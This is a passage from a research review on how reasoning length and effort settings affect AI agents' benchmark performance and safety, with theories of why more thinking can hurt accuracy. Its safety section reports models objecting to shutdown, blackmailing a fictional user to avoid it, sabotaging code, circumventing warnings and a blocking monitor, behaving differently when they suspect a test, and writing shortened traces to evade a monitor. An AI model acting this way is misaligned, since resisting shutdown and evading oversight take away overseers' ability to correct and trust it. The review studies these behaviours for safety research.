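Changing the interface made a bigger difference than any of this. With native function calling, a model requests each action in a fixed format that software can read directly, instead of describing it in ordinary text. This raised o1's success rate at high effort from 29.1% to 47.7% and cut its overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05, so some of its apparent preference for imagination may have been trouble with the text format. On a separate test of tool use over several turns, function calling raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%,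 and Cuadron and colleagues conclude that function calling can't fully explain the larger gain.

### Agents of 2026 at different effort settings

The main public evidence on newer agents is how their scores change with the effort setting, but that setting also affects how much an agent reads and checks. Low effort can even produce the behaviour that Cuadron and colleagues call overthinking. Anthropic warns that at low effort in long agent tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. An agent that skips a search has to rely on what it already believes, even if it has written very little.

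Claude Sonnet 5.5's newer "between_tools" setting, which makes the model respond without thinking first, comes closer to isolating the effect of thinking than older controls do. Researchers could compare it with ordinary adaptive thinking at the same effort level to test whether an agent benefits from planning before it has seen any evidence.

Coding tests show most clearly how scores change with effort. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* charts several models' scores at all five effort settings. The charts don't print exact values, so the figures below are approximate readings for Claude Opus 5 at the top three settings. Frontier-Bench and CursorBench are sets of agent tasks, and the third test is an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

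| Test | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench | 39% | 44% | 43% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 | 65 |
| CursorBench | 67% | 69% | 70% |

Raising effort from high to extra high improved scores on all three tests. Raising it again to maximum lowered two scores by one or two points and raised the third by less than one, while costing 12–15% more per task. The technology news site The Decoder summarized the pattern by saying that higher effort can cost more and perform worse. The decline is unclear, however, because each Frontier-Bench score averages five attempts per task, and a one-point drop could easily be chance.

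Two other Claude models on the same charts did improve when moved from the second-highest setting to the maximum. Opus 4.8 gained two to three points on each test, and Fable 5 gained about two on Frontier-Bench and CursorBench. So the maximum setting isn't harmful to coding agents in general, and Opus 5 may have already got most of the benefit of thinking at the setting below.

The choice of model can matter more than the effort setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports results on FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks based on real changes to open-source software. On its Diamond subset, Fable 5 passed 30.2% at extra high effort, compared with 14.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.4% for GPT-5.5. Even at medium effort, Fable 5 beat every other model at any effort level.

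Results are less clear on a long business simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, negotiating with suppliers by email, managing stock and setting prices. Anthropic ran Fable 5 at every effort level and got the highest final balance, $5,680, at high effort. It first named maximum effort as the best level and corrected this two days later.

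This is weak evidence that too much thinking hurts performance. If effort made no difference, each of the five levels would be equally likely to come first, and the maximum would fail to win four times out of five. Anthropic doesn't print the other four balances, so readers can't tell whether the maximum setting fell far behind or narrowly missed first place. At most, the result suggests that thinking harder doesn't reliably make an agent better at running a shop.

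Time limits can also make extra thinking look harmful. An agent that runs out of time may fail even if the extra thinking improved every decision it made. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Anthropic changed the software that runs the agent because the old software timed out 2.7 times as often at extra high effort. The difference came from how the old software waited for commands to finish, not from the quality of the model's reasoning.

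### What the headline scores leave out

Developers usually publish one score per test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports the highest score reached at any effort level. A table of such scores can't show whether performance falls as effort rises. Picking the highest score also favours lucky results, and Guan and colleagues overstated losses for the same reason when they picked the best point in each trace.

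Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mostly lists scores at the highest effort setting, but two of Fable 5.2's scores come from lower settings. The model scored 49.1% on a newer version of FrontierCode at extra high effort, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, at high effort. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose those levels. The model may have scored worse at maximum effort, or maximum effort may have been too slow or expensive to be worth running.

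Newer agents can also do as well or better in less time or at lower cost. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in roughly 75 minutes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model matched or beat Fable 5 on coding tests at about half the cost per task. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show that any one of them would improve by thinking less.

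The recommended settings for how much an agent should think keep changing. In Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, the default for coding was extra high, and the company warned of runaway token use at the maximum setting on long tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. Anthropic also says that the same setting produces a different amount of thinking in Sonnet 5.5 than in Sonnet 5, so customers who have found the best setting for one model have to test again when they move to a new one.

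## Does longer reasoning amplify undesirable behaviour?

Longer reasoning makes some models behave worse and others better, and on most safety questions it makes little difference. In the best-known case of harm, Claude Sonnet 4 objected more often to being switched off when researchers asked it to reason for longer. OpenAI's o3 objected slightly less often with longer reasoning. More reasoning can also help a model refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have carried out. Several 2026 studies report that reasoning weakens safety, but they mostly compare a model with reasoning on and off, or before and after training, so they provide little evidence about the effect of length.

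### Stated willingness to be switched off

Gema and colleagues also tested their nine models on 15 sets of multiple-choice safety questions that people had written for an earlier project. The sets cover subjects such as seeking power, cooperating with other AI systems and accepting changes to one's own goals. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about being shut down or replaced, and the researchers measured the share of answers that expressed no wish to survive. They used the controlled setup, so a tendency for confused runs to go on longer can't explain the results.

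As the reasoning got longer, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1. With 953 questions, chance alone would rarely move such a percentage by more than four or five points, so Sonnet 4's drop is almost certainly real, while o3's rise could be due to chance. Even at its most accepting, Sonnet 4 objected to shutdown in about 40% of its answers, so longer reasoning strengthened a tendency that was already easy to see.

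Gema and colleagues discussed Survival Instinct because its trends were clear, but it isn't typical of the 15 question sets. Of the 135 combinations of model and question set in their full results, about 110 had flat or noisy trends. Alibaba's two models account for most of the rest. On questions about accepting new training goals, several models gave less desirable answers once they reasoned at all, but the effect mostly levelled off as the reasoning got longer. This suggests that the effect came from switching from no reasoning to some reasoning, rather than from length.

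The prompts may have contributed to Sonnet 4's drop. They told the model to use its whole budget when reasoning was on, but to answer directly without thinking when it was off. A model told to keep writing about its own shutdown may fill the space with second thoughts. The published results with the milder prompt, which let the model stop early, don't cover these questions.

### How the answers changed

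Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the subject, for example by writing that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it expressed some preference for continuing to operate but discussed shutdown mainly in terms of usefulness. With 16,384 tokens, its language became more emotional, and one answer described "a deep reluctance" about no longer being able to interact, learn or help. The model also often questioned whether such a preference was real or simulated, which Gema and colleagues consider less worrying than a plain wish to survive.

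In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model is asked how it feels about this. With the small budget, Sonnet 4 chose "I am okay with that". Its reasoning mentioned a possible preference for continued existence, but gave more weight to users having the best assistant. With the large budget, it first chose the same option for much the same reason. It then noted that the question was about its subjective experience, reported a "subtle reluctance", and switched to "I am not okay with that", though its final answer still conceded that the replacement might make sense.

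The switch resembles Claude Opus 4's behaviour on the counting questions, where it reached the right answer and then abandoned it, but the unplugging question has no right answer in the same sense. The question is about how the model feels, which the long response addresses, while the short one addresses whether the replacement is a good idea. Some of the fall from 60% to 47% may therefore come from the model reading the questions more literally.

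The forced choice between two options also exaggerates the change. In another question, Sonnet 4 was asked whether it would mind being turned off. With reasoning disabled, it wrote that it was uncertain about its own experience and chose "I wouldn't mind", partly because the instructions told it to pick an option directly. After long reasoning, it expressed the same uncertainty but chose "I would mind", saying this was the more honest report of what it found when it introspected. The scoring counts these as opposite answers, although the two explanations have a lot in common.

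### From a stated preference to conduct

A multiple-choice answer about shutdown is weak evidence of what a model would do, because nobody switches the model off after it answers and it has no means of preventing a shutdown. A model that objects to shutdown in its answers might still comply, just as an employee may mind losing a job and still hand over the work properly. A model that always chooses the accepting answer might still resist a shutdown that would stop it from finishing a task.

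Tests in which the model can act provide better evidence because they measure what it does, although the scenarios are still artificial. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. It also describes four newer kinds of failure in models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Researchers could connect these tests to the Survival Instinct result by running Sonnet 4 through a shutdown scenario at several reasoning lengths, to see whether its resistance increases at the same lengths as its objections.

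Such an experiment would also help settle whether longer reasoning creates the wish to survive or reveals one that doesn't show in short answers. Gema and colleagues suggest that without reasoning, Sonnet 4 may give a simplified denial, which would fit the idea that it learned a stock reply in training. Alternatively, the reasoning itself may create the preference, because once the model has written that it senses some reluctance, it can build on that in the paragraphs that follow.

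The published answers fit both explanations. The preference already appears in traces written with the 1,024-token budget, so the larger budget mainly changed how much weight the model gave it. The model's reports of introspection can't settle the question, because it has learned from human writing how someone contemplating their own end would sound. A better test would compare actions. The model should sometimes resist shutdown even with little reasoning if short answers hide a stable disposition, but only after long reasoning if length creates the preference.

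For an agent that always reasons at length before it acts, it matters less whether a wish to survive was there from the start or arose during reasoning, since either could affect its actions. But the difference matters for testing, because short tests would miss a preference that appears only in long traces. Gema and colleagues therefore recommend testing safety across the full range of reasoning lengths.

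### When more reasoning exposes a harmful aim

The clearest evidence that reasoning can improve safety comes from requests whose harmful purpose isn't obvious. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. In one condition, the request appeared openly in the input. In the others, the model had to infer the harmful aim from information spread across a text of up to 64,000 tokens.

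The models almost always behaved safely when the harmful request was explicit, averaging 100% in short inputs and 95% in the longest. When they had to infer the aim, the averages fell to 52–60% in short inputs and 40–45% in the longest. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B dropped from at least 90% in short inputs to 37–44% in the longest. Failure to understand the text doesn't explain the drop, because models could reconstruct harmless aims presented in the same way. They often worked out the user's harmful aim and then helped with it.

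Raising the effort setting increased refusals, especially when inputs were longer or inferring the aim took more steps. Fu and colleagues conclude from the reasoning traces that part of the improvement came from better recognition of harmful intent. The extra reasoning cost more and did not eliminate unsafe answers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that longer reasoning makes models less safe. Refusals rose even though more reasoning should make a model better at working out a hidden request and fulfilling it.

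However, in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues that Hu and colleagues reviewed, forcing models to shorten their traces could make their answers less harmful. The two results can both be true. A model that doesn't yet see what a request is for needs more reasoning to recognize the danger, but once it has recognized the danger, it may use further reasoning to find an excuse to help.

### Many refusals are settled early

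Reasoning length may have little effect in either direction if a model has mostly settled whether to refuse before it has done much reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found strong signs of this in four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). The study used 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones, because a model can fail either by helping with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones.

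The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the model's final decision from its internal state at the first token of the trace. Given one trace that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier could tell which was which 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier that saw only the first token's text did little better than chance, so the information was in the model's internal state, not in the token itself.

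Some requests are so clear that a model needs no time to decide, so an early prediction doesn't prove that reasoning is useless. Ri and colleagues therefore cut each trace at several points, starting at 20% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. Even at the earliest cut, answers from the same point seldom disagreed. Disagreement was below 0.2 on a scale where 1 means an even split between refusing and complying. A model that gave the same decision in 95% of its answers from a cut would score 0.19.

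Even when the answers from one cut agree, the decision may not be settled, because a model could consistently comply at the 20% mark and consistently refuse at the end. To test this more directly, the researchers ran a second experiment. They looked for places where the text of a trace swung from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or back, and sampled 100 final answers before and after each swing. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a swing. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three quarters of swings occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

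A few swings did affect the answer, nearly always in the direction the text suggested. So these models can change their decisions about safety while reasoning, but rarely do. A trace in which a model seems to weigh a request carefully is poor evidence that the weighing affected the outcome.

Ri and colleagues also compared the models with thinking on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority decision. Where decisions changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three of the models complied more often with both kinds of prompt, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often. Thinking therefore changed how readily the models refused, but did not make them better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point, the test that comes closest to measuring the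 effect of length, did not change this pattern.

These findings may not carry over to the requests that Fu and colleagues used. A model can't decide whether to refuse until it has some idea of what the user wants, and working out a scattered request may take many tokens. Ri and colleagues cite studies of ordinary questions that support this distinction. Researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal state early on when the question was easy, but much less so when it was hard. Ri and colleagues also tested small and mid-sized models, with at most about 20 billion parameters, and they measured refusals rather than attitudes to shutdown. Sonnet 4's late switch on the unplugging question shows that some answers change late in a trace.

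### Reasoning mode under adversarial prompts

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models refused harmful requests with reasoning off and on, at a limit of 4,096 tokens. The table gives refusal rates for the two models that can run in both modes, on plain harmful requests and on three kinds of adversarial prompt, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals.

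| Type of prompt | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | GLM-4.6, reasoning off | GLM-4.6, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial, first kind | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial, second kind | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| Adversarial, third kind | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

Reasoning had almost no effect on refusals of plain requests, but it lowered refusals for every kind of adversarial prompt, by 6 to 35 points. A third comparison in the paper is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which were trained separately, so differences between them could come from training rather than from reasoning.

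The refusal rates in the table compare only thinking on and thinking off, so they don't show whether a 4,000-token trace is more dangerous than a 1,000-token one. Most of the harm could come with the first few hundred tokens. The direction of the effect also varies between models. Ri and colleagues also found Qwen3-8B more compliant with thinking on, but they found GPT-OSS-20B less compliant. How developers train a model to reason about safety probably determines whether reasoning makes it more or less willing to help with a harmful request.

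To argue that longer reasoning does more damage, Wu and colleagues use a measure they call the alignment loss rate. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 9% without reasoning to 21% at a limit of 2,048 tokens and 33% at 4,096. Despite its name, the measure has nothing to do with harmful behaviour. It is the share of a model's accuracy on competition mathematics that disappears when the researchers add distracting material to the prompt:

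alignment loss rate = (accuracy on clean prompts − accuracy on disturbed prompts) / accuracy on clean prompts

As Qwen3-14B's reasoning limit grew, its accuracy on the disturbed prompts rose from 28.8% to 32.9%. The loss rate still went up because accuracy on the clean prompts rose much more, from 31.7% to 49.2%. The distractions cancelled most of the benefit of extra reasoning, which is a weakness, but the model still did slightly better on disturbed prompts with more reasoning than with none.

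### Training on reasoning can weaken refusals

Training a model to reason can make it less safe even if the training material contains nothing harmful. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two small conventional models from Alibaba on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general problem-solving with long reasoning traces. They gave the models 300 harmful requests before and after the training. The share of requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

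A classifier reading the trained models' internal states could still separate harmful from harmless requests with about 98% accuracy. A second classifier had been able to predict from the original models' states whether they would refuse, but for the trained models it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure to act on the danger rather than a failure to recognise it.

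The effect did not appear in two training runs on a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, in small models from Google and Mistral, or when the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model on a different set of mathematics problems. Some of these negative results follow from the researchers' definition, which requires safety to get worse while reasoning ability holds steady or improves. Training on the other mathematics problems made reasoning ability worse, so it could not meet the definition regardless of its effect on safety. Google's model had mixed safety results, and Mistral's did not become more willing to help with harmful requests.

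Zhu and colleagues also prevented the damage by adding a training penalty that kept the model's internal states from drifting too far from those associated with refusal. This restored safety in both affected models and preserved their scores on reasoning tests, so they did not have to become less safe to reason better.

None of this isolates the effect of length, because training on long traces changes the model's parameters and usually makes its traces longer too. Researchers could separate the two by varying the trained model's reasoning budget. If it complied with harmful requests equally often at every budget, the parameter changes would be responsible. If the extra compliance appeared only in long traces, the problem would lie in how the trained model uses its reasoning, and a shorter budget could help.

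### What one developer reports by effort setting

For current models, such comparisons would most likely appear in the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several misbehaviour rates at maximum reasoning effort. In one test, where the agent meets a warning or an access restriction during office work, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In another, where a second model has just blocked the agent's action as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

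Testing at maximum effort guards against approving a model on its short answers alone, but a rate at one setting can't show whether behaviour gets better or worse as effort rises. At the same effort setting, the two models differ by 45 points on the warnings test. That is much more than the 13 points by which longer reasoning moved Sonnet 4 on the shutdown questions, although the tests are too different for a strict comparison.

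The card does give one result at two effort levels. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, counted how often GPT-6 Astra's trace mentioned that the model might be in a test. The rate was 41.1% at extra high effort and 50.6% at maximum. A longer trace has more chances to include such a remark, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model was more suspicious at maximum effort.

Still, it makes good behaviour at high effort harder to interpret. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment research site, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural safety tests. If longer reasoning helps a model notice that it is being tested, its measured misbehaviour could fall as reasoning gets longer, while its behaviour outside tests stays the same or gets worse. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence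 either way.

Shorter reasoning also has a safety drawback, because developers read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI found that telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was reading its trace could make it write a disproportionately short one, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that had access only to the trace. A developer who limits trace length to stop a model from reasoning its way into misbehaviour would also have less text in which to detect it.

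## Why would more thinking make an answer worse?

More thinking can make an answer worse if each extra step risks a mistake that the model never corrects, or if the model keeps applying a slightly wrong procedure. In very long traces, models may also lose track of their own intermediate results. Training better explains why models waste tokens than why they lose accuracy. Distractors like those in the counting tasks reduce accuracy further by giving the model misleading information to work on.

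### Smaller steps, more chances to slip

A model can add seven numbers in six steps of one addition each, or in two steps of three additions each. Smaller steps are easier to get right, but there are more of them, and an error in any one makes the total wrong.

An invented example shows how these two effects produce a best length. Suppose a model can split a task into N steps, and the answer is right only if every step is right. Each step fails with probability 0.01 + 0.6/N². The 0.01 is a risk that splitting can't remove, such as miscopying a number. The 0.6/N² is the risk from the difficulty of the step itself, which shrinks as the steps get smaller.

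| Steps | Chance that a given step fails | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 4.8% | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.9% | 0.86 |
| 16 | 1.2% | 0.82 |
| 32 | 1.1% | 0.71 |

Beyond eight steps, splitting the task further hardly makes each step easier, but every new step still carries the 1% risk. If a stronger model reduced the 0.6 to 0.15, the best length would fall to four steps, with a 0.92 chance of success.

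Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turned this trade-off into a formula for accuracy after N steps:

A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]ᴺ

T is the number of operations the task needs, M is the number the model can handle in one step, C is the hardest task the model's training prepared it for, and α is a constant. The first bracket is the chance that the model sets up the next step correctly, and the second is the chance that it then gets the right result. Accuracy rises with N, peaks and falls. When set-up errors are rare, the peak is near √(TC/2)/M, so quadrupling T roughly doubles the best length, and doubling M halves it. For a broader class of error functions, the researchers prove only that a lower bound on the best length moves in these directions, which doesn't prove that the best length itself does.

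Their cleanest evidence comes from small GPT-2 models that they trained on long sums. A control token set how many additions the model did in each step. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 94% with eight, 89% with twelve and 68% with twenty-four. When the researchers then rewarded a model only for right answers, it came to favour five steps.

They also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which are not reasoning models, on 30 hard competition problems. They varied the length of the solutions by showing the models examples of different complexity, and collected 60 solutions to each problem. The best length fell from 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 for the one with 72 billion. But the examples only influenced the length, so the longest solutions may include many in which the model had trouble with the problem. Other comparisons in which the model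 determines the length have the same weakness.

*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) similarly reports that the best reasoning length is longer for harder problems and shorter for stronger models within the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds that accuracy peaks at a certain reasoning length across a range of logic and state-tracking tasks.

The formula's main weakness is that no later step can undo an error. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as just another way of dividing up the task. Suppose instead that at each step, a correct trace has a 1% chance of going wrong and a wrong trace has a 20% chance of being corrected. As the trace gets longer, its chance of being wrong levels off at about 5% (0.01/0.21). Without correction, only 13% of traces would still be right after 200 steps.

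Zhou and colleagues' results in mathematics look much more like the case with repair. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step and no repair, it would take only about four steps to produce the 3.6-point loss they measured. Accumulating slips are therefore a better explanation for models that work straight through a problem than for reasoning models that check their work.

### A best length from the number of choices

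In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) object that this account relies on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty. They treat reasoning as a series of choices among a limited number of options. They argue that the error in choosing among m options grows as m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent dimensions the model uses to represent the text.

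If d is 2, the error grows in proportion to the number of options. Choosing directly among 1,000 possible answers gives an error of 1,000 units. Three choices among ten options each give 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 units, and seven choices among about 2.7 options each give 19. With twenty choices among about 1.4 options each, the error rises again to 28. The number of options can be a fraction because it is an effective number, which falls when several paths lead to the same answer. In general, the best number of steps is (2/d) × ln N for N possible answers, with e^(d/2) options at each step. If each step already has fewer options than that, further thinking only adds error.

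Both theories imply that stronger models need fewer steps, but they differ on how a problem's difficulty affects the best length. In Nadgir and colleagues' theory, the best length depends on the number of possible answers, so a hard problem doesn't necessarily need a long trace. Their formula adds up the errors of all the steps, so it also leaves out the possibility that later steps correct earlier mistakes.

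The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two conventional models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, by changing the prompt. Errors were mostly lowest at intermediate lengths. For the AIME competition, they divided the problems into four groups, choosing the division that gave the clearest signal, but the hardest group still showed no clear best length. They acknowledge that these experiments don't prove that a best length exists.

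### Repeating a slightly wrong procedure

More steps can also do harm without any random slips. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, analysed a simple model that finds the hidden weights connecting inputs to outputs in a set of examples. In training, the model learns to estimate the weights with a single update. At test time it applies the same update repeatedly and adds each new estimate to its input, so that each estimate plays the role of a reasoning step. The error that remains after t steps is:

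error after t steps = (I − AS/α)ᵗ × initial error

A is the update rule the model learned, S summarizes the examples in the prompt, α is the number of examples per unknown weight, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. A good rule shrinks every part of the error at each step, but if training left the rule slightly off, some part can grow instead.

Suppose one part of the error starts at 10 and halves with each step, while another starts at 0.1 and grows by 10% with each step. The total falls from 10.1 to about 0.25 after eight steps, because the first part shrinks by more than the second part grows. After that the reverse is true, and the total rises to 1.7 by step 30 and exceeds its starting value by step 50.

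In this theory, whether a model overthinks depends mainly on how many different tasks it saw in training. With 100 unknown weights and noise-free examples, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 350 training tasks if each prompt has 200 examples, and about 158 if each has 400. Below the threshold, there is a best number of steps, which grows without limit as the number of tasks approaches the threshold. Above it, extra steps don't increase the error in the long run, although they stop helping if the prompt has too few examples to determine the weights.

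Takanami and Pehlevan also trained two less restricted attention models on the same kind of problem and found the same broad patterns. Depending on the setting, the error kept falling, levelled off, or fell and then rose. These are still very small models that estimate numbers, and they cannot check an estimate or decide to stop. The theory therefore shows how refinement could become harmful, but not that it does so in a language model.

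Of Gema and colleagues' results, those on predicting student grades seem to fit this mechanism best. Claude Opus 4 relied more and more on sleep as it reasoned longer, and we wouldn't expect random slips to drift consistently in one direction. The theory might also explain why graded examples in the prompt helped, since more examples can make repeated refinement stable. A simpler explanation is that the models adapted the grade of the most similar student.

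The theory also implies that better training increases the length at which reasoning stops helping, whereas Wu and colleagues expect the best length to shrink as models improve. Researchers could test the two predictions by measuring the best length on a fixed set of problems for successive versions of a model. The result wouldn't be decisive, because a better model might both take larger steps and refine its answers more reliably.

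### Losing track in a long trace

Some tasks require an exact record that changes at every step, such as the order of sixteen items after a series of swaps. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that each step of such a task is riskier than the one before. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier text, and they propose that as the trace grows, attention spreads over more tokens and picks out the current state less clearly. They write the chance of an error at step d as:

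ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the starting error rate and γ/L is its increase per step. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimate a starting rate of 2% and an increase of 0.1 percentage points per step. If the rate stayed at 2%, about 64% of 22-step traces would be free of errors, but with the increase, only about 50% are. The researchers call the point where accuracy falls below 50% the deterministic horizon, and it ranged from 19 to 31 steps across the twelve models they tested.

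GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. These are different puzzles, so the results show that longer tasks are harder, not that reasoning longer about the same task does harm. Guo and colleagues describe extended reasoning as the cause of the failures, but when they prompted the models to reason at greater length, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points. That is too small to count as a real gain, but if their claim were right, accuracy should have fallen.

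The evidence that attention is responsible is also thin. In five open models, attention became more spread out as traces grew, and accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out. But attention and accuracy both change with the number of steps, so a correlation is expected even if neither affects the other. The researchers estimate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to a weakening of attention to key tokens, which they didn't measure separately.

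They also argue that the models' architecture causes the limit, because training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. But they tested only one small model, and a larger model or more data might produce a bigger gain. The evidence for letting models call a program is stronger, and it doesn't depend on what causes the errors. On puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, the models solved 17–42% by reasoning alone and 76–94% when they could call a program that computes the answer exactly.

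### What training rewards

A reward that depends only on the final answer gives a model little reason to be brief, and on easy questions it gives none. The reason lies in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and GRPO compares each one's reward with the group's average. Responses that beat the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If every response is right, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A 900-token answer to "2 plus 3" then earns the same reward as a 40-token one. A habit of checking that helps on hard problems can carry over to easy ones, where this kind of training does nothing to remove it.

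Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that GRPO also favours long responses when the answer is wrong, because it divides the update for each response by the response's length. Suppose two of four responses are right and two are wrong, which gives the right ones a score of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Each token then gets a penalty of 0.01 in a wrong response of 100 tokens, but only 0.0001 in one of 10,000 tokens. GRPO divides the reward for right responses in the same way, so each token gets more reward in a short one, and training pushes the model towards short responses when the answer is right.

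Five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, include the same division, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because all the pieces of text have the same length.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and a second division that gave extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, so the flaw doesn't explain all of the lengthening. After the reward had mostly stopped improving, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while maintaining accuracy.

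This result offers another reason why long answers are more often wrong. A model trained with the flawed loss learns to write at length when it is failing, so its wrong answers are longer even if length does no harm. Su and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, because training their models to be brief shortened right answers by 10–25% and wrong answers by more.

Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, an overview of work from early 2025, lists DAPO, another modification of GRPO. DAPO averages the loss over all the tokens in a group of responses, so that a token in a long wrong answer counts as much as one in a short wrong answer. Some developers go further and penalize the model for each token it generates. Outsiders don't know which loss the developers of the leading commercial models use, so they can't tell whether those models ever had this bias.

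Reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning longer. When Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems, its responses became shorter as its accuracy rose. They argue that rewarding right answers moves a model towards its best reasoning length, whether its reasoning starts out too long or too short. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* reports that different training algorithms end at a similar length for a given model and task. If that is generally true, a biased loss may affect the final average length less than Liu and colleagues' result suggests. However, the pull towards the best length is weak where accuracy barely changes with length. In the GPT-2 experiment, eight steps took 60% more work than five but lowered accuracy by only two points.

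Studies reviewed by Hu and colleagues point to another source of waste: a model's internal state often contains information about whether its current answer is correct, but the model doesn't reliably use it to stop reasoning. Another study found that overthinking often begins when a model's quick first answer conflicts with its later reasoning. When a model checks its work in the reasoning trace, it mostly confirms the answer it already has, but training on such checks makes its first answer more accurate. Developers may therefore have a good reason to train on these checks even though most are redundant when the model is in use.

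### How to tell the mechanisms apart

The theory based on choices is left out of the table below because it predicts much the same curve as accumulating slips.

| Mechanism | Explains wasted tokens? | Explains lost accuracy? | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating slips | No | Yes, if the model rarely repairs errors | Continuations from the same correct point fail in different ways |
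| Repeating a flawed procedure | No | Yes | Continuations drift towards the same wrong answer |
| Attention limits | No | Yes, on tasks that need an exact record | Moving the current state to a fresh, short prompt makes the next steps more accurate |
| Training incentives | Yes | Mostly not | Retraining with a corrected loss shortens answers without changing accuracy |

The last of these observations has already been made for Liu and colleagues' small model. For the others, the evidence is suggestive at best. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a few problems produced many of the runs that lost a correct answer. This suggests that something about those problems, such as a tempting wrong method, led the model astray, although slips could also be more common on problems with difficult steps. Checking whether these runs ended in the same wrong answer for a given problem would help distinguish the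 two explanations.

Claude Opus 4's answer of 26 on the game-counting question looks more like the result of a flawed procedure applied repeatedly than an accumulation of slips, because its arithmetic was correct and it kept trying to use the percentages. Researchers could test this by sampling many continuations of a similar trace from an open model and counting how often they reach the same number.

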